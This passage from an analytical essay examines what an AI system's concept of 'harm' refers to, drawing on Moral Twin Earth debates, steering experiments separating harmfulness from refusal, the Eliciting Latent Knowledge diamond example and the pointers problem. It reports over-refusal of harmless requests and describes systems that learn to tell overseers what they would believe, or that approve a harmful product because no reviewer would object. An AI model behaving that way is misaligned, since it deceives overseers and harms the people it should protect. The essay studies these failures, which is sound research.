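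The system would respond in the same way to a recording of last week's flame, so its state might refer to a pattern in the readings and not to fire. Letting it turn the camera or request another temperature reading helps, because an ordinary recording can't respond to such requests, but a sufficiently detailed simulation could. People would be in the same position if they were brains in a vat, so this possibility alone is no reason to deny that the system refers to fire, though it does limit what we can establish from the readings. The system also depends on others to investigate further, for example by digging up the peat when the camera shows smoke rising from a moor.

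The table shows how informative each test is about what a concept refers to:

| Test | Fire or red, text alone | Fire or red, live sensors | File, for an agent that can open it | Number or word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting described cases | Partly: can't separate fire from reported fire | Partly: the cases are still descriptions | Partly: better with real files | Yes: the message can contain the case itself |
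| Changing the thing without describing it | No | Partly: a simulation could give the same readings | Yes | Yes |
| Settling a disagreement by examining the thing together | No | Partly: the system may need someone to investigate for it | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing ratings with people's | No: measures conceptions | No: measures conceptions | No: measures conceptions | No: measures conceptions |
| Comparing the arrangement of concepts | Partly: rules out some candidates | Partly: rules out some candidates | Partly: rules out some candidates | Partly: rules out some candidates |
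| Inspecting and altering internal states | Partly: shows which descriptions matter | Partly: shows which readings matter | Yes, if the tester also changes the files | Yes, if the tester also changes the numbers or words |

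## What about concepts such as harm, which name no kind of object?

A tester can light a fire in front of a system's camera, but she can't show it harm in the same way. She can show it a broken arm, an empty bank account or a letter that ruined somebody's reputation. Each involves harm to someone, but they share nothing she can point to. A system told to avoid harm has to work out what they have in common, and so do the people checking whether it has succeeded.

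### Why harm is harder than fire

Putnam's speaker could point to a glass of water and use "water" to mean anything that is the same liquid, because samples of water share a structure that chemists later discovered. A broken arm, a theft and a slander are all harms, but they don't seem to share a structure that scientists could find by examining them more closely.

Whether something harms a person also depends on her interests. A stiff finger may end a violinist's career but hardly bother a singer. Harm usually depends on a comparison as well. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg leaves the patient worse off than he was a year ago, but better off than he would have been without the operation. Most people would say the surgeon did him no harm overall. Nobody can observe what would have happened to him without the operation, so even this easy judgment relies on inference.

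A doctor can establish that a solvent damages the liver, but she can't determine by examination whether a secret affair harms a husband who never finds out, or whether a baker harms his rival by selling better bread. People who agree on all the facts still disagree about such cases. Someone who can't recognise an elm can defer to a botanist, but there are no comparable experts on the boundary of harm. People could stipulate whether fuel burning in an engine counts as a fire, because little depends on it, but stipulating what counts as harm is harder because they blame, punish and compensate each other for it.

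### Moral Twin Earth

If two communities apply "harm" to different things, Putnam's argument about water suggests that their words refer to different things. Horgan and Timmons (1992) challenged this view of moral words in *Troubles on moral twin earth*. They were criticising philosophers who hold that moral facts are objective facts about the natural world and that moral words refer to natural properties through causal connections. Richard Boyd, for example, holds that a word refers to a property if causal connections between the two tend to make what people say with the word more accurate over time.

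Väyrynen sets out the argument in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Suppose people on Earth call an action "good" if it produces the most happiness overall, while people on Moral Twin Earth call an action "good" if they could will everyone to act that way. Both communities use the word to decide what to do and to criticise those who act otherwise. Since different properties govern the two uses, the causal theory implies that the words refer to different properties. An Earthling who says it is good to kill one innocent person to save many would then not be contradicting a Twin Earthling who denies this. Horgan and Timmons think the two would clearly be contradicting each other, so they reject the causal theory for moral words.

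Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, add a real case that Putnam described. Putnam's colleague, the philosopher Robert Nozick, held that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally wrong. Both men had thought hard about the question, and it seems unlikely that more thought would have led them to agree. If their moral standards differed that deeply, the causal theory seems to imply that they were using "wrong" for different properties and were not really disagreeing.

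Suppose, similarly, that people on Earth call an action harmful if it makes someone's life go worse, and people on Twin Earth call it harmful if it affects someone without her consent. A boxer who suffers brain damage in a match he agreed to is harmed only in the Earth sense, while a landlady whose lodger secretly reads her diary, with no further consequences, is harmed only in the Twin Earth sense. If people from both planets sat on a jury deciding whether to compensate the boxer, they would think they disagreed.

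One possible reply is that the two communities do not really disagree. This need not make morality subjective. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees that each community could be stating objective truths about the property its own word refers to. But the jurors would still have to decide whether to pay the boxer.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how the jurors could disagree even if they mean different things by "harm". They argue that people often use a word in competing ways to negotiate, usually without saying so, how everyone should use it. The jurors would then be disagreeing about which concept of harm a court should apply. This plausibly explains many disputes about harm, because they often continue after everyone has accepted the same facts.

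Väyrynen defends Boyd's theory by asking what would happen if both communities kept reasoning without bias. If their uses of "good" converged, the theory would imply that they had referred to the same property all along, as Horgan and Timmons want. If their uses never converged, the communities would have to differ in their starting beliefs, their methods or the role they give the word. Väyrynen thinks it would then no longer be clear that they meant the same thing. This answers the objection, but it makes reference depend on how a very long inquiry would turn out, which nobody can check in advance.

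*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* instead ties the reference of moral words to natural facts about humans. If "harm" works this way, two human communities could refer to the same thing despite their different habits, and perhaps a machine could too. The proposal seems more helpful for poisoning than for the diary, since facts about human bodies settle what is poisonous to people.

These replies differ on a model whose "harm" state responds only to a lack of consent. On the causal theory, the state refers to something other than harm. If the state's practical role determines its reference, it may refer to harm, in which case the model is wrong to treat boxing as harmless because the boxers consent. The boxer faces the same danger either way, so for a concept like harm, it may matter more whether the system's verdicts are acceptable than whether its concept refers to the same thing as ours.

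A researcher could know exactly what activates a model's "harm" state and still have to decide whether those things are harmful. Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, points out that we can learn what water is by learning that H₂O regulates our concept of water, but we can't learn moral truths in the same way.

### Harm, judged harm and refusal

Chatbots learn about harm partly from people who judge their answers, and they also learn to refuse certain requests. A state that researchers label "harm" could therefore refer to harm itself, to what the raters would judge harmful, or to requests of a kind to be refused. Most requests for help with a crime fit all three. Other cases separate them:

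| Case | Harm | What raters would judge harmful | Requests to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solvent slowly damages workers' livers and nobody has noticed | Yes | No | No |
| A film without explanation shows a doctor painfully resetting a shoulder | No, overall | Perhaps | No |
| A landslide injures a family | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user asks for a company's confidential but harmless instructions to its chatbot | No | No | Yes, if the company forbids it |

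Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They studied three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it.

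At each point, they calculated the average activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other requests by

*s* = cos(*x*, *m*₁) − cos(*x*, *m*₂)

where *x* is the activity for the request, *m*₁ is the average for refused harmful requests, and *m*₂ is the average for accepted harmless ones. The cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, so a positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

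The informative cases were the model's mistakes. At the end of the request, the model's internal states for harmful requests that it accepted were mostly closer to those for other harmful requests, and its states for harmless requests that it refused were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the formatting markers, the states instead grouped by whether the model refused the request. The wrongly refused requests came from a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Zhao and colleagues give the example of asking how to "kill the lights" in a room. If such requests are grouped with harmless ones at the end of the request, the model's state there probably depends on more than alarming words.

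Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one at the first point to get a harmfulness direction, and got a refusal direction from the second point in a similar way. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the researchers added the harmfulness direction, and up to 100% when they added the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

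Both directions could produce refusals, so the researchers needed a test in which they would have opposite effects. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the model should answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made models start answering "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". A change in the model's assessment of how harmful the request is can explain why the harmfulness direction produces refusals in one test and "Certainly" in the other, but a general push towards negative replies can't.

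This is good evidence that these models have a state for harmfulness that is separate from their state for refusal. It doesn't show whether that state responds to harm itself or to what people judge harmful, because people decided which requests in the test collections were harmful. The direction also concerns requests, and a request for help with a crime has not yet hurt anyone, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the same state would respond to a report of a landslide. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. So the models may not have a single concept that covers everything people call harm.

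### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains why human judgements alone can't separate what is true from what people believe. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The system may be able to tell that the diamond is gone, so the owners train it to answer questions about the vault, rewarding answers that match their own judgement.

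A system could earn that reward by reporting whether the diamond is there or by predicting what a person who watched the footage would believe. Suppose the owners label 10,000 cases and a hidden theft misleads them in 200. A system that reports the truth matches 98% of their labels, and a system that reports what they would believe matches all of them, so training favours the second system. If the owners keep only the 9,800 cases they got right, both systems match every label, and adding more labels of the same kind would give no reason to prefer either.

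The diamond example also works with harm, where one system reports harm and the other reports what raters would judge harmful. More time and better instruments would reduce the raters' mistakes, but a system could still learn to predict what these better-informed raters would say. To tell the two systems apart, researchers need more than the labels, such as evidence from inside the system about what it is calculating.

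The owners could open the vault, and doctors can test the workers' blood in the solvent case, but no test will settle whether the secret affair harmed the husband. On some philosophical accounts, harm, like colour, depends on how people respond to things under suitable conditions. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, argues that one extension of the Moral Twin Earth argument fails against such accounts of basic notions like harm and benefit. If such an account is right, people judging under those conditions can't be wrong about what is harmful, though a hurried rater still can be.

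### Valuing things that may not exist

Wentworth describes a deeper version of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines ranking possible worlds for an AI system, based on pictures it shows him. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely appears in the news. He doesn't notice it in the pictures, so he ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If he ranks another world low because its pictures include news broadcasts showing mass graves, the system may learn that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

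Wentworth wants the system to act on what is really happening, because he cares about people's actual happiness, not his estimate of it. But happiness, like most of what he values, is a latent variable in his model of the world. In his formal version, a person chooses actions to maximise the expected value of *u*(*X*), where *X* stands for the variables in her model and *u* measures how much she values each combination of them. Most of these variables never appear in her sense data. Some concern people she will never meet or affect, so her behaviour can't reveal how much she values their happiness.

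Some of the variables a person cares about may also correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A system that used this person's model of the world would make bad predictions, but a better model might contain no ghosts for the person's utility function *u* to apply to. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another system's model, correspond to the variables a person cares about, and what "correspond" means.

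Harm is a more legitimate concept than ghosts, but it also names no kind of object. To judge whether a surgeon harmed her patient, we compare his life with the one he would have had without the operation. That other life exists only in our models of what would have happened. An AI system that predicts events well may divide up the possibilities differently and have no single variable for how well his life would have gone.

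A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argued against imposing a general rule for translating such variables. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to respond, so a system could try to learn how they would want it to handle these cases. This seems sensible, although the system would have to learn those views from people's words and behaviour too.

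### When a system misreads what people want

A system can misjudge people's values from their behaviour if it understands a situation differently from them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane without realising it is one. An observer who assumes she knows about the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

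Rane and colleagues analyse this as a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from her actions. The usual method looks for rewards *R* that would make her path *ζ* a sensible one, given how the world really works, *T*. They infer her rewards together with her own simplified picture of the world, *T*′:

*P*(*R*, *T*′ | *ζ*) ∝ *P*(*ζ* | *R*, *T*′) · *P*(*R*, *T*′)

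They also use an earlier theorem to limit how much a system's performance can change if it ignores *T*′. The difference is at most

*γ* · *R*ₘₐₓ · *D* / (1 − *γ*)²

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward for one step, *D* is the largest mismatch between *T* and *T*′, and *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With *R*ₘₐₓ = 1, *D* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.9, the limit is 9, and the most that anyone could earn in total is 10. So a small misunderstanding could be very costly. With *γ* = 0.99, the limit rises to 990, although nobody could then earn more than 100. The formula therefore gives a ceiling on the damage, which can be far above anything that could happen.

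To test whether such errors occur in practice, they simulated people walking through mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some of the blocks had light-coloured notches that they could walk through. In the hardest case, the walker preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the notches, so she could reach pink in only one of three mazes and went to yellow in the others. The usual method confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. The method that also accounted for what she had noticed correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

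Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker had noticed and preferred. In the hardest case, 70% correctly answered that the walker preferred pink, and 98% or 99% were right in each of the other three cases. The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the method that accounted for the notches, compared with 0.76 for the usual method. But each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that notches are hard to see and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who overlooks them. People might make this inference less often without the hint.

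The walker who overlooks a notch may have the usual concept of a wall and only have missed a fact about this one, so the experiment tests a mismatch in what people notice or know more than a mismatch in extension. A mismatch in knowledge is enough to mislead a system about harm. Rane and colleagues mention a teenager who vapes because he doesn't know the health risks. His vaping is no evidence that he wants to damage his lungs, but a system that learned what harms people from what they avoid would conclude that vaping does him no harm.

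### What a good model of language may already contain

On a more hopeful view, a language model could learn from human writing what people mean by "harm", even if its own categories differ from theirs. Similarly, it doesn't need to believe in ghosts to use the word "ghost" as people do, because it has learned what people say about them.

People also distinguish in writing between what is harmful and what is considered harmful. Many people who worked with asbestos thought it was safe, and later writers describe both what those workers believed and what the dust was doing to their lungs. A model that treated "harmful" and "considered harmful at the time" as the same would predict such accounts badly. A model trained on these accounts may therefore have learned both concepts before any rater judged its answers. Its training text will also include many arguments about cases like the boxer and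 the diary, so it may have learned where people agree and disagree.

This is a good reason to expect that a capable model can work out what someone means by an instruction to avoid harm, but it doesn't show which concept guides the model's actions. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a model could refuse a request even though its internal state for harmfulness grouped it with harmless ones. A more capable system could make the opposite and more dangerous mistake. When asked about the solvent, it might explain that liver damage can go unnoticed for years, then approve the product because no reviewer would object.
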